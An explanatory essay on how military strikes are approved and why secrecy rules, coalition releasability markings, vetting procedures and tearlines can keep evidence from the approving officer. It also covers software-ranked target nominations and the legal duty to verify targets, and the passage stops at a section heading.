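# Secrecy rules, coalition intelligence sharing and what the approver of a military strike can see

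## How strikes are approved and why evidence is withheld from the approver

A military strike is approved when an officer authorises an attack on a particular place, object or person. This officer, the approver, may act for a whole coalition or for one country in it. Approvers rarely gather evidence themselves. They work from a target package, a file that analysts and planners compile from satellite images, intercepted communications, informants' reports and, increasingly, software output. Secrecy rules cover most of this material and can keep part of it from the approver. An officer with full authority to order an attack may not be allowed to read the report that first led analysts to the target.

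The person who approves a strike may not be allowed to see the evidence for it, because authority to attack and permission to read secrets come from different people, for different reasons. Commanders and governments delegate the authority to attack, intelligence agencies and allied governments decide who can read what they have collected, and nobody is responsible for making the two match.

### From nomination to attack

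The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American military's doctrine on targeting, divides the process into six phases. So does NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2017), which the alliance revised in 2021. In both, the joint force commander starts the process by issuing objectives and priorities. In a NATO operation, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, also approves the broad categories of targets the force may attack.

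Analysts then look for things that perform some function for the adversary. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes an example from an American targeting manual, in which a front company that ships weapons for a terrorist network would be a target, while the network itself is the adversary and not a target. The earliest form of target nomination is proposing such an entity as a potential target. When someone does this, the staff opens an electronic folder on the entity, a set of web pages and links that holds the intelligence, the planning and the legal notes.

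Target development fills the folder. At the basic stage, NATO asks for the target's identification, location, function, significance and description. At the intermediate stage, analysts work out how losing the target would affect the adversary and how the adversary might cope, and the target joins a list of candidates. The advanced stage adds what an attacker needs, such as precise coordinates. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) makes the joint force primarily responsible for this work, but the force relies on agencies such as the Defense Intelligence Agency, which help case by case. Much of the folder's content therefore comes from organisations outside the approver's chain of command.

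The next step is vetting, in which intelligence agencies check that the description of the target is accurate. American doctrine makes it optional, and the commander asks for it when there is a high risk that analysts have misjudged what a place is for or that civilians also use it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that vetting every target would strain the agencies and take attention from the risky cases. They add that the agencies' answers do not limit the commander's authority to attack. NATO's nearest equivalent is "quality control", which intelligence staff coordinate at least one level of command above the task force.

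A board then validates the candidate target by checking whether an attack would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when and how troops may use force). NATO also requires the board to consider the accuracy and credibility of the sources, which the American definition does not. The intelligence staff brief the board on this, so its members hear a judgement about the sources rather than read what the sources reported.

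Validated targets go on a joint target list, or on a restricted list if some condition attaches to attacking them. In a second, separate round of nomination, the commanders of the air, land and sea components, national agencies and the joint commander's own staff pick the validated targets they want attacked in a coming period. The air component normally merges their choices into one list in order of priority. Meanwhile, specialists match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to civilians. The joint commander, who is the approver at this stage, approves, rejects or changes the list. If the expected civilian harm exceeds a set limit, American officers refer the target to the Secretary of Defense or the President. NATO officers refer sensitive targets to the alliance's supreme commander or to the Council.

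Even after a target is approved, the country whose aircraft are assigned to it can refuse to attack. *Optimizing Coalition Air Warfare* (Jacobsen and Andersen, 2019) describes how a central American headquarters assigns targets to different countries' jets, and how each country's red card holder team must agree before its own jets strike. NATO gives the same power to a "national approval authority", who has national legal, policy and targeting advisers and refers a target back to the capital if it falls outside the limits set there. This is only a power to withhold one country's forces, so a red card holder who doubts the evidence can keep their own pilots out of a strike, but another coalition member may still carry it out. If nobody objects, units receive their orders and plan the attack in detail. They must still call it off if they find that the target is not a military one.

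When a target appears unexpectedly, staffs compress the steps used for a planned strike into the current period of operations, usually 24 hours, and authority often moves down the ranks to keep up. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Changing the Rules of Engagement* reported that during the campaign against Islamic State, the coalition let the task force commander or his deputy decide on strikes that might kill civilians, a decision previously made by the head of US Central Command. Delegating the power to approve strikes does not by itself give an officer access to secrets that the superior could read.

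The speed of strikes also depends on work done long beforehand. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the British defence institute RUSI, cites reports of nearly 900 strikes, more than one a minute, in the first 12 hours of the American operation against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. RUSI attributes the scale to decades of data collected from many sources. An approver in such a campaign must therefore rely on evidence that other people gathered long before, under whatever secrecy terms they agreed at the time.

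### The secrecy rules

Classification levels are the coarsest of the secrecy rules. Governments grade a secret by the harm its disclosure would do. The United States has three grades: Confidential (damage to national security), Secret (serious damage) and Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage). A clearance makes a person eligible to read material up to a given grade, but they must also have a need to know, meaning that their task requires the particular document. This requirement limits how much any one careless or disloyal reader can give away. NATO distributes target intelligence on a "strict need-to-know basis". In practice, the people who hold the secret judge who needs it, and they may conclude that an approver's task requires the finding but not the source, even though an approver would seem to have as good a need as anyone.

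A compartment is a set of secrets open only to people whom its managers have admitted individually, whatever their clearance. It typically protects a way of collecting intelligence, such as a tapped cable. Two officers with the same rank and the same Top Secret clearance can therefore open the same folder and see different things. Special access programmes apply the same idea, usually to a capability or an operation, such as a weapon that the enemy does not know exists, and add safeguards beyond the normal ones for the classification grade. Sometimes the existence of a compartment or programme is also secret, so an officer outside it does not know to ask for access.

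Under originator control, whoever supplied a piece of information decides who else may receive or use it. An American general holding a British report therefore cannot choose to show it to a Danish colleague on personal judgement, however urgent the strike. Releasability markings record these decisions. NOFORN bars all foreign nationals, while REL opens a document to the countries listed after it, often those of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). Procedures carry these markings too. A list of directives from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2017) shows the American instruction on approving sensitive targets as "S//REL" (Secret, releasable to certain countries). An officer from any other country could not read the procedure, let alone a file that had gone through it.

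NATO uses the American method for estimating civilian harm, but the technical weapons data and computer models behind an estimate may not be available to every member. For cyber attacks, which stay under national control, NATO staff may have little insight into how a country developed the target. The country has to give them only the minimum needed for a legal review. A coalition approver can therefore face gaps in both the evidence that the target is military and the estimate of what the attack will do to people nearby.

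All these rules can apply to one page. The strictest marking generally governs the whole page, so a single NOFORN paragraph bars every ally from the page until someone splits it up or writes a tearline, a version without the source details.

### The case for withholding, and its limits

One reason to withhold evidence from the approver is that a report can reveal its source, though much of this secrecy can look like obstruction to anyone who has never handled an informant. Suppose an informant passes on something that a militia leader told four people in a room. If the leader reads the report, or a close paraphrase, he knows that one of the four talked. Exposed informants die, flee or go silent, and others who were considering the same risk are deterred. Exposing a technical source is less deadly, but the source is still lost, because a group that learns its enemy can hear its radios will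 replace them. Every later decision suffers, including decisions not to attack, because the intercepts that locate a weapons store may also reveal that a family has moved in upstairs.

Allies reason in much the same way. A government that shares an informant's report is trusting another government with the informant's life. If the recipient passes on even one report without permission, the supplier can stop sharing altogether. Coalition members that collect little intelligence themselves have the most to lose, so even an officer whom the rules prevent from seeing a report has some reason to support them.

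The attack can also expose the source, no matter who has read the file. If only three people knew what was in a house, the enemy can narrow its search for the source to those three once the house is bombed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore want commanders to weigh "intelligence gained or lost" before an attack, and want the agencies to have another chance to raise such concerns if much time has passed since validation.

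A toy calculation helps show how far the risk of leaks justifies withholding evidence from the approver. If each reader of a report has one chance in a thousand of leaking it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among n readers is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 2% for twenty readers and 63% for a thousand. On these made-up numbers, the case against general circulation is overwhelming, but adding one named reader to a short list raises the risk by only about a tenth of a percentage point. This somewhat understates the risk of admitting an approver, who will want a lawyer and an intelligence adviser to read the report too and who, in a coalition, may owe the capital an explanation. It also ignores the possibility that an ally would stop sharing intelligence over a single unauthorised reader. Even so, the risk of leaks is a much better argument for keeping the list of readers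 short than for excluding the approver from it.

Agencies and commanders also have different incentives. An agency directly suffers the loss of a source, while the commander answers for a mistaken strike. Vetting does not change this, because under American doctrine the agencies' responses are meant to clarify the risk and uncertainty around a target, and expressly not to reduce or share in the risk of the strike. The people who know the source best therefore don't answer for acting on it. Nobody in the process bears the full consequences of both a lost source and a mistaken strike, though this doesn't prove that agencies withhold too much.

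### Three reasons for a missing page

If the package gives an approver a conclusion without supporting evidence, the approver may be in any of three situations, each of which calls for a different remedy.

The approver may lack the necessary clearance, or may not have been admitted to the compartment. A single government can fix either problem itself. Whoever manages the compartment can admit the approver, or a superior who already has access can make the decision instead.

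An approver may be unable to see the evidence because their country is not on its release list. A promotion or higher national clearance would not help, because the restriction is based on nationality. Only the country that supplied the intelligence can lift it, which may take a request to that country's capital. Until it does, the approver must either accept an ally's word or refuse the strike.

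An approver may also miss evidence because staff have shortened the file, even when no rule forbids access to it. Target development produces very large folders, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff expect targeting staff to condense each one into a brief. The commander then normally hears a summary of the whole plan. With hundreds of targets on a list, a commander probably couldn't get through them any other way. The full folder is still available, though, and an approver with doubts and an hour to spare could open it.

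These differences affect who is to blame for missing evidence as well as how to fix the problem. An officer who never asked for an unrestricted document is harder to defend than one whose request an ally refused. But the approver may be unable to tell why evidence is missing, and an officer who assumes it is secret will probably not ask for it.

### When software makes the nomination

A machine-generated nomination is a target nomination that software has produced or ranked from many data sources and passed to people, who still decide whether to attack. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The definition includes ranking because an officer with time for only ten of two hundred targets will look at the ten the software ranked highest. Computers have helped plan attacks for decades, as *AI in Military Decision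 Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) points out, but older programs followed fixed rules and gave the same output for the same input. Newer ones extract statistical patterns from large bodies of data, and often nobody can easily trace how they got from input to output. The paper also questions the usual name for these tools, "decision support", because in many instances they appear to diminish the human role they are supposed to support.

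An invented case shows how the secrecy rules apply to such a nomination. The target is a two-storey workshop at the edge of a town, where insurgents are said to assemble rockets. The evidence is a satellite image, a report from an informant who works for a Five Eyes ally, an intercepted phone call and a machine score of 0.91. The ally has released its report only to Americans inside one compartment. The intercept is in another compartment, open to admitted officers from the Five Eyes. The whole coalition may see the image and the score, but the package does not list the score's inputs. Three officers read the package.

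| Evidence | American officer admitted to every compartment | American officer without those admissions | Coalition officer from outside the Five Eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite image | One image of eleven | One image of eleven | One image of eleven |
| Informant's report | The ally's text, without the informant's name | "A reliable source reports rocket assembly" | Only a joint line for report and intercept: "Multiple sources confirm rocket assembly" |
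| Intercept | Transcript and analyst's comments | "Other reporting supports this" | The same joint line |
| Machine score | 0.91, inputs unknown | 0.91, inputs unknown | 0.91, inputs unknown |

The officer with full access has reasons to hesitate. The informant has never been inside the building and is repeating what a cousin said. The caller on the intercept mentions "the workshop" without an address, and an analyst matched it to the building. Neither weakness appears in the line that the other American reads, and the coalition officer, who knows least, gets the most confident sentence. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the details that would identify a source, such as who was in the room or how the information travelled, are often the same ones that would make a careful reader doubt the claim. An editor who removes them to protect the source also removes the reasons for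 doubt.

Even the officer with access to every compartment cannot check whether the informant has been wrong before, because the ally has withheld the informant's name. That officer also cannot tell what the 0.91 score is based on, because nobody listed the software's inputs. If the software used the informant's report and the intercept, the score repeats evidence already in the package and confirms nothing, but none of the three officers can find this out from the file. Even a complete list might tell the other two officers little, since they could be barred from seeing some of the inputs.

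All three officers are allowed to see the other ten images, but the briefer left them out to save space. In this invented case, these images show bread vans leaving the yard every morning.

A commander could assign any of these officers to approve strikes. Would anything approvers receive in place of the evidence let them catch a mistaken nomination, and would the answer change if a machine had made the nomination?

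## What approvers are given in place of the evidence: written procedures

An approver who cannot see the sources may instead receive the intelligence agencies' votes on the target, an assessment of what intelligence would be lost if it were attacked, confidence labels, anonymous descriptions of the sources, and tearlines. The source descriptions are the most useful of these for seeing why a nomination might be wrong, but staff may cut them from the copies they make for readers with less access.

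The published rules on what approvers are given in place of the evidence are mostly American, and several are old. The most detailed is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's instruction on target development, from May 2016. The Pentagon marked it "For Official Use Only" and, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*, would not explain why it was online. A later edition may have changed some of the details below. Aftergood notes that the instruction does not govern the CIA's own strikes. The Pentagon released its 2018 targeting doctrine after a freedom-of-information request.

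The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, sets the rules on describing sources. According to a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists, the directive on sourcing dates from January 2015 and the one on tearlines from September 2012. Both are still on ODNI's own list, *Intelligence Community Directives*.

### Vetting votes

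The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Targeting* (2007) lists vetting as an addition to the target development section of American doctrine. Under the 2016 instruction, the joint force sends the target's folder to four agencies: the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency (which intercepts communications) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which analyses satellite images). It may invite other agencies, but it does not need their votes.

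The agencies check nine elements, including the target's location, its function, the expected effect of attacking it, and the sourcing. Each agency votes only on what its own kind of intelligence can show, and has four voting options.

| Vote | Meaning | Must the agency explain itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Concur | The agency agrees with the description of the target | No |
| Concur with comments | It agrees, but has found minor errors or has something to add | It gives the comments, but need not say why it agrees |
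| Nonconcur | It disagrees with the description | Yes |
| Abstain | It lacks the expertise or the intelligence to check | It must state that this is the reason |

An approver therefore gets an explanation when an agency objects, but may get none when all four agree. This seems backwards, because a mistaken agreement can lead to a strike on the wrong building, which is worse than the missed target that may result from a mistaken objection.

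A vote also doesn't show how confident an agency is. One agency might think it 60% likely that the workshop from the invented case makes rockets, and another 95%. Both could vote "concur", because the vetting rules require a "reasonable level of confidence" and attach no number to it.

The votes also don't show whether the agencies relied on separate evidence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell specialised agencies to abstain if they have no original reporting, which should stop the National Security Agency from endorsing an informant's story when it has no intercepts. But the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency draw on all kinds of sources, so it seems both could concur because of the same informant. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that the workshop makes rockets, and an informant is four times as likely to report that it does if this is true as if it is false. One such report raises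 the chance to 80%, and a second, independent one raises it to 94%. If both agencies relied on the same report, the chance stays at 80%, but the approver sees two "concur" votes in either case.

The rules handle missing votes better. Staff may not record an agency's silence as an abstention. They must try to obtain the vote and, if they fail, tell the commander or whoever validates the target that it never came. If staff record a vote wrongly, the agency can demand a correction and take the dispute to the Joint Staff. The procedure has no equivalent step for an approver who wants to know why an agency concurred, though it does not prevent a commander from asking.

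Agencies normally have ten working days to vote on a batch of about twenty targets. A commander who can justify the hurry may ask for answers within 48 hours. Equipment and units that plainly belong to the enemy's armed forces don't need vetting, and in a crisis troops may attack other things that nobody has vetted. The joint force limits how old the supporting intelligence may be, and a target removed from the list for exceeding that limit should be vetted again. Otherwise, the agencies vote again only if the target's function seems to have changed significantly.

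### The case for leaving sources to specialists

There is a good argument for giving a commander votes instead of reports. An analyst who has listened to one group for two years can tell when its members are joking, and an informant's handler knows that the informant exaggerates when he needs money. A commander reading the same material would miss much of this and might give too much weight to one vivid phone call. Commanders also have little time, and the agencies can compare a new report with others that outsiders are not allowed to read. On this view, an approver who overrules the specialists after an hour with the file is more likely to introduce an error than to catch one.

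This is a reason for specialists to judge the sources, but it doesn't justify keeping their reasoning from the approver. A comment such as "The informant is reliable but has this second-hand" takes one line and reveals little. The voting form already has room for comments, and requiring one sentence of explanation with every "concur" would add at most eighty sentences to a batch of twenty targets.

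The specialists also answer a narrower question than the approver does. They vote on whether the target has the function described in its folder, and under the rules they must leave any concerns about attacking it for validation. The approver must decide whether the evidence is good enough for this particular attack, a decision that also involves a legal duty to verify the target. Evidence that would justify bombing an isolated shed at night might not justify bombing a workshop beside a school. The approver therefore needs to know how strong the specialists' agreement is and what it depends on, which can't be learned from the vote alone.

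If each agency votes only on its own kind of intelligence, no voter is responsible for the case as a whole. The commander and staff have to combine the votes and take that responsibility, though they may have seen less of the evidence than any of the voters.

### What an attack would cost in intelligence

The approver receives an intelligence gain and loss assessment, which describes what the agencies would stop learning if the target disappeared. *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing that lawyers later filed in court, describes the assessment as part of vetting. By 2016 the Joint Chiefs had separated the assessment from vetting. Agencies now raise their concerns when they vote, but a concern about losing a source does not change the vote.

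An agency that wants to protect a target must show that the target currently yields significant intelligence available nowhere else, and must explain what the agency would gain if the target were left alone and lose if it were attacked. When operations are imminent, the approver or a targeting board also receives options for limiting the loss and a recommendation on whether to attack. The agency can ask for the target to be put on the restricted list. The joint force must acknowledge the request, but its commander decides whether to grant it.

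None of this tests whether the target's description in the folder is correct. It may even mislead an approver, who could take an agency's worry about losing a source at the workshop as a sign that the evidence about the workshop is excellent. The source might be valuable for something else, such as conversations about the group's finances.

When no concern is recorded, an approver also cannot tell from the record alone whether the agencies searched hard and found nothing or barely looked. Before vetting, the joint force can meet the minimum requirement by writing "none identified at this time". If no agency adds anything, the record then reads "No Intelligence Gain/Loss concerns Submitted During IC Vetting" (IC stands for the intelligence community).

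### Confidence labels and source descriptions

Analysts attach a confidence label to each entry in the target's database record, so a folder can show high confidence in a building's location and low confidence in its use. If an analyst forgets to choose a label, the system inserts "Truth Cannot Be Judged". An approver who sees that label may be reading an analyst's deliberate warning or a default inserted because nobody chose one.

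An entry's date can also mislead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define the "date of last information" as the date when someone created or revised the entry. If an analyst corrects the wording today, the entry gets today's date, even if it relies on a two-year-old photograph.

Source descriptions can make up for much of this. The Joint Chiefs require target developers to document their sources under ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, which calls for a "source descriptor", a short account of whatever affects a source's credibility. It may cover the source's access, motives, possible bias and expertise, the age of the information and the possibility that an enemy planted it. For the informant in the workshop case, it might read: "Reliable in the past, but has never entered the building and is repeating another person's account." This descriptor gives the approver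 the main reason for doubt without mentioning the cousin.

ODNI also describes a "source summary statement" for the evidence as a whole. It should set out the sources' strengths and weaknesses, name the sources that matter most to the conclusion, and say which of them meaningfully support or contradict each other. It could therefore warn an approver that two agencies had relied on one informant. However, ODNI only "strongly encourages" these statements, and *ICD 203*, its directive on analytic standards, also encourages them without requiring them.

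Two exceptions weaken the sourcing rules where an approver most needs them. Staff who prepare a sanitised copy should keep the sourcing information, but they may alter it or, "if necessary", remove it. In a crisis or a fast-moving military operation, an agency may issue its analysis without full sourcing if it reissues the document as soon as feasible and within 30 days, which may be weeks after the strike. ODNI provides no procedure for readers to contest the removal of a source description, although an analyst who substantially rewrites one must disclose and explain the change.

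### Tearlines

A tearline leaves out the source details, but ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* requires the tearline's facts and judgements to be consistent with the original report. This rule forbids false summaries, but a tearline can comply and still omit the report's doubts. For example, it could say "A source reports that insurgents assemble rockets in the workshop" when the original report says that the source heard this from a cousin.

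The writer may leave out whole categories of information, including any compartmented information, information from sensitive foreign partners, and counterintelligence information. The last category could include a suspicion that the informant works for the other side.

ODNI requires agencies to indicate how credible the source is in tearlines that warn of specific threats inside the United States, and to write "undetermined" if they know too little to judge. It has no such requirement for tearlines about targets abroad, so a police chief warned of a plot in his city may learn more about the source's credibility than an officer about to approve an air strike. If an agency changes its view of a source's credibility, however, it must tell everyone who received the tearline.

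The right to challenge is clearer for tearlines than for any of the other substitutes. An agency can request a tearline and propose its wording. If the agency that owns the report refuses, it must give reasons, and the requester can appeal to that agency's head and then to the Director of National Intelligence. The deadlines are less suited to strikes, because a routine request can take seven days and the 24-hour procedure applies only to imminent threats to Americans or to the United States. A request about a militia commander who will leave a house tomorrow doesn't qualify for the faster procedure unless he poses such a threat.

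### Admission to the compartment

An approver can also ask to read the original report. ODNI wants citations to contain enough information for an authorised reader to find the source. Even if staff remove everything else from a citation, they may leave an unclassified serial number, which the approver can use to request the document.

Neither the sourcing directive nor the tearline directive provides a way to admit a reader to a compartment for a single case, so the people who manage the compartment still decide whether to admit the approver. In 2015 ODNI planned for software that would open cited sources to readers with the right digital credentials, but this would only speed up access for people already entitled to it.

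Experience in targeting does not give someone the necessary access either. The Joint Targeting School (2026), which trains American and allied personnel for targeting duties, requires only a Secret clearance, so its graduates can know the procedures thoroughly and still be ineligible for any Top Secret compartment.

### What the rules promise coalition officers

Staff are required to give very little of this to an approver from another country. The American vetting rules require them to tell the joint force commander or the validating officer about a missing vote, but do not mention an allied approver, who may still be responsible for the strike. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the rules for approving an attack in Afghanistan in 2009 depended on the nationality of the aircraft or other platform carrying it out. Moving a strike from an American jet to an allied one could therefore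 change who had to approve it, while access to the file stayed the same.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell target developers to use releasable sources for coalition and NATO operations and to mark their products for the widest possible distribution. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) likewise calls for tearlines at the lowest classification that still protects the source. These instructions get more documents to coalition officers, but they don't guarantee a fair picture. If an analyst builds the folder from releasable reports alone, and the only report that casts doubt on the target is marked NOFORN, an ally can read the entire folder and never learn of the doubt.

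Foreign disclosure officers decide many of these cases. The organisation that produced the target material, or the joint force's own disclosure officer, may approve or refuse its release. Requests for exceptions to the release policy go through the regional command to the Defense Intelligence Agency, unless the command already has authority to grant them. Material drawn from American spy satellites also involves the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The instruction sets no deadline for an answer. A coalition officer who wants a tearline would presumably need an American agency to request it, since ODNI wrote the procedure for those agencies. The tearline must also comply with the separate policy on disclosing intelligence to foreigners.

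NATO doctrine offers a coalition approver somewhat more in principle. An earlier edition, replaced in November 2021, instructed the board that validates targets to consider the credibility of the sources. But the country that supplied a report still decides how much the board can be told about it.

### Whether the rules cover software

ODNI's directives on sourcing and tearlines do not mention artificial intelligence or algorithms. The sourcing directive defines a source broadly enough to include a database or a single data record, so an analyst could arguably cite a machine score as a source. The analyst would then have to describe the score's accuracy, completeness and possible bias. For intelligence sources, that description must come from the source document, so if the software produces only a number, such as 0.91, the analyst has nothing to base the description on.

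The directive also requires agencies to report new types of source that don't fit the standard citation, so that ODNI can consider guidance for them. In December 2024 ODNI issued a standard for citing open-source and commercially available information. One reason given in the standard, as quoted by MeriTalk, is the increasing usefulness of AI. Because the standard covers open and commercial material, it would not obviously apply to a score computed from secret intercepts.

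American targeting doctrine gained an appendix on "targeting automation" in 2007 and still had one in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2018 edition. But the vetting procedure has no step for checking a judgement that software has made by combining several kinds of intelligence. In the workshop case, the National Security Agency could confirm the intercept and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency could confirm the image, but neither agency's vote would cover how the software weighed the two against each other.

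An existing Joint Chiefs of Staff rule might help. It calls for the folder to preserve all the intelligence used to develop a target, including drone video and other material that does not fit in the main database, so that the agencies can review it. Read literally, the rule would oblige staff to list the inputs behind the 0.91 score. An agency could then see whether the software had counted the informant's report twice, but not how much the report had contributed to the score.

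The size of the batches may be a bigger obstacle. With twenty targets in each batch, the agencies would need 45 batches to vet 900 targets, roughly the number of strikes reported for the first 12 hours of the operation against Iran. In practice they would need fewer, because some strikes share a target, plainly military targets are exempt, and agencies can vet others years ahead. But if software kept proposing new and ambiguous targets during a campaign, commanders would have to choose between waiting for the votes and striking without them.

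## What the law asks of an approver who cannot see the evidence

Commanders have a legal duty to verify a target, whether they strike without waiting for the agencies' votes or have every vote but cannot read the reports behind them. Neither the treaty containing this duty nor the military manuals that explain it settle whether an approver may rely on evidence that only other people have read. On the reading that fits them best, approvers can leave a source's identity to specialists, but must find out how good the evidence is and refuse to approve the strike if nobody will tell them.

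### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States never joined the treaty, but it accepts that customary law obliges it to take feasible precautions to verify targets.

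States generally take "feasible" to mean whatever is practicable at the time, considering both humanitarian and military needs. An agency could argue that protecting an informant is a military need, so showing the approver that informant's report is not feasible. This argument has some merit, but letting one more named person read the report adds little to the risk of a leak. The argument also excuses the approver only from checking, and doesn't make anyone more certain about what is in the building.

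If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the treaty requires the attacker to treat them as one. If the doubt is about a place that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, the attacker must presume that it is not in military use. The workshop in the invented case would probably count as such a place. The treaty does not specify how much doubt it takes, and few wartime decisions are free of doubt. In its 1987 commentary on the treaty, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that even slight doubt obliges the people planning an attack to call for more information and, if need be, more reconnaissance. An approver who cannot see the sources will nearly always have slight doubt, and so ought at least to ask for more information.

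Lawyers judge the decision by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. Several states, including Britain and Canada, declared when they ratified the treaty that commanders must base their decisions on the information reasonably available to them. Under the British military manual of 2004, a commander who makes reasonable efforts to gather intelligence, reviews what is available and decides in good faith does not automatically break the law if the target turns out to be civilian.

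The American manual on the law of war also uses a "good faith" standard, and lawyers disagree about what it requires. Some think the decision must be reasonable as well as sincere, while others think the wording could make the test entirely subjective. An approver who has received only one line about the workshop would meet a subjective test by sincerely believing that line, but an objective test would also require that a competent officer in the same position find it believable.

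### Available to whom?

The phrase "available to them" is easy to apply when nobody on the attacker's side knows the truth. But suppose the approver's own government holds a report, in a secret compartment, that the workshop is a bakery, and the approver, who never sees the report, approves the strike. Was the report "reasonably available"?

The declarations and the British manual suggest that it was not, since they refer to what is available to the commander. This approach is also fairer in a criminal trial. An officer who asked the right questions and got a misleading answer did not choose to attack a bakery, and a conviction would punish that officer for someone else's decision.

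The argument for answering yes is that the duty also binds the state, which already has the report. The state could show it to the approver, or to someone else with the power to stop the strike, perhaps within minutes. If secrecy rules could make such a report count as unavailable, a government could reduce what it must legally verify by tightening those rules, which is hard to reconcile with doing "everything feasible".

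Both answers can be right, because a state can break its obligations without any individual committing a crime. Whether evidence counts as available would then depend on where it is and whose conduct is in question.

| Where the evidence is | Available to the officer? | Available to the officer's state? |
|---|---|---|
| In the full folder, which the officer may open | Yes, if there is time | Yes |
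| In a compartment run by the officer's own government | Only if someone admits the officer or answers questions about it | Yes |
| With an ally | Only if the ally agrees | Only if the ally agrees |

Approvers can affect some of these conditions. An approver who never asked for a report can't easily claim that it was unavailable, so approvers have good reason to keep a record of requests and refusals.

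The hardest case is a report from an ally, because the approver's state cannot order its release and, if the ally refuses, may know no more than the approver does. A state can still ask for the report, and it can agree on terms for such requests before it joins a coalition.

### Relying on other people's checks

The most permissive view of the approver's duty is that relying on a sound vetting system is enough. Article 57 gives this view some support because it places the duty on those who plan attacks as well as those who decide on them, which suggests that a staff can share the work. The ICRC's commentary also accepts that planners and decision-makers will act on what others tell them and cannot be expected to know the target personally. Commanders already trust specialists on coordinates and blast effects, which few commanders could calculate themselves.

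But the commentary also states that this does not reduce their responsibility, and that evaluating the information must include "a serious check of its accuracy". The approver needs a reason to believe that whoever made that check did it well. An American commander can ask the agencies how often the targets they vetted turned out to be wrong, but an officer from another country may know little about how the ally's analysts work. The quality of a partner's work can also vary a lot. RAND researchers who studied the 2017 battle for Raqqa warned that the Syrian Democratic Forces, a local partner of the United States, probably gathered intelligence less rigorously than the coalition did, which could expose American forces to errors or manipulation.

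A system with several checks can still fail if the checks share a flaw. In 1999, during its air campaign against Yugoslavia, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because none of the military or intelligence databases that staff used to verify targets had the embassy's correct location. Checking every database would not have revealed the error.

It therefore seems reasonable for the approver to rely on vetting for the facts that the agencies have checked, if the approver has some evidence that their checks work. But the approver can't determine from the vetting alone whether the remaining doubt is small enough for this attack.

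### Finding out how good the evidence is

A stricter view is that no approver can decide reasonably without knowing the quality of the sources, the age of their information and what else might explain it. The approver would not usually need the sources' names. American analytic standards already require analysts to describe the credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate facts from assumptions and consider alternatives, so the analyst should have done this work before an approver asks for it. But Congress has since ordered yearly training in the standards, which suggests that analysts do not always follow them.

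Without this information, approvers can easily misread a conclusion. Under the American standards, "likely" can mean a probability of only 55%, so an analyst who calls the workshop "likely" to be a rocket factory may still think there is a 45% chance that it is not. Analysts rate their confidence in their own judgement on a separate scale, and they sometimes mix up the two. The Department of Defense has acknowledged that its operations and intelligence staffs also use different terms for certainty. An approver who must be "reasonably certain" could therefore understand the analyst to be making a much stronger claim than the analyst intended.

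Old information can be just as misleading. Suppose insurgents have a one in ten chance of leaving a building in any month. If a report correctly placed them there six months ago, the chance that they have been there ever since is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Even if the source is excellent, an approver who doesn't know the report's date might treat their presence as certain.

Alternative explanations are useful because they help people decide what to check next. Vans leaving a yard before dawn could be coming from a rocket workshop or a bakery. Once somebody has raised the possibility of a bakery, a drone crew can follow a van to see whether it stops at shops.

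On 29 August 2021 an American air strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The strike team had told the officer with authority to attack that it was "beyond reasonably certain" that the aid worker's car was the threat it was tracking. The US Air Force's inspector general later blamed a mistaken interpretation of the intelligence and confirmation bias, among other factors. The officer could not have told from the team's statement whether it had seriously considered any innocent explanation. Asking for alternative explanations would have been more useful than asking how certain the team was, though it might not have prevented the strike, because the team believed a suicide attack was imminent and might not have thought of a good alternative.

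Agencies can object that even a description of a source may identify it. Often a vaguer description would be enough, such as "one source, second-hand, two months old". In some cases that will still reveal too much, and the approver will see only the conclusion.

### Refusing the strike

On the strictest view, an approver who can't get this minimum must refuse to approve the strike. The rule on doubt supports this view, at least for a place that is normally civilian, because an approver who doesn't know whether the source ever saw the building has little basis for thinking the doubt is small. Refusals also give an agency that wants the workshop destroyed a reason to describe its source better, which it would have little incentive to do if approvers always accepted bare conclusions.

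The main argument against refusal is that it can also get people killed, because if the workshop does make rockets, someone will fire them. A strict rule might also block the wrong strikes, because agencies protect their best sources most closely. The approver could reject a target identified by an informant in the enemy's headquarters and accept one supported by a vague report that anyone may read. Troops under fire also cannot wait for a source description.

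Feasibility already allows for urgency, since fewer checks are practicable in ten minutes than in ten days. An approver who refuses can still pass the decision to a superior who has access to the compartment, so that someone reads the evidence and the source stays protected. This doesn't work if an ally holds the evidence and will not show it to anyone in the approver's government. In that case, refusal seems right, at least for a planned strike on a place that is normally civilian. If approvers could waive the minimum whenever it was hard to obtain, they would waive it in the cases where it matters most.

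An approver has to notice that information is missing before they can refuse a strike because of it. A tearline without a source description is visibly incomplete, but one that describes the source favourably and leaves out an analyst's doubts may look complete. Only the supplier of the intelligence can prevent an approver from being misled in this way.

### What the supplier owes

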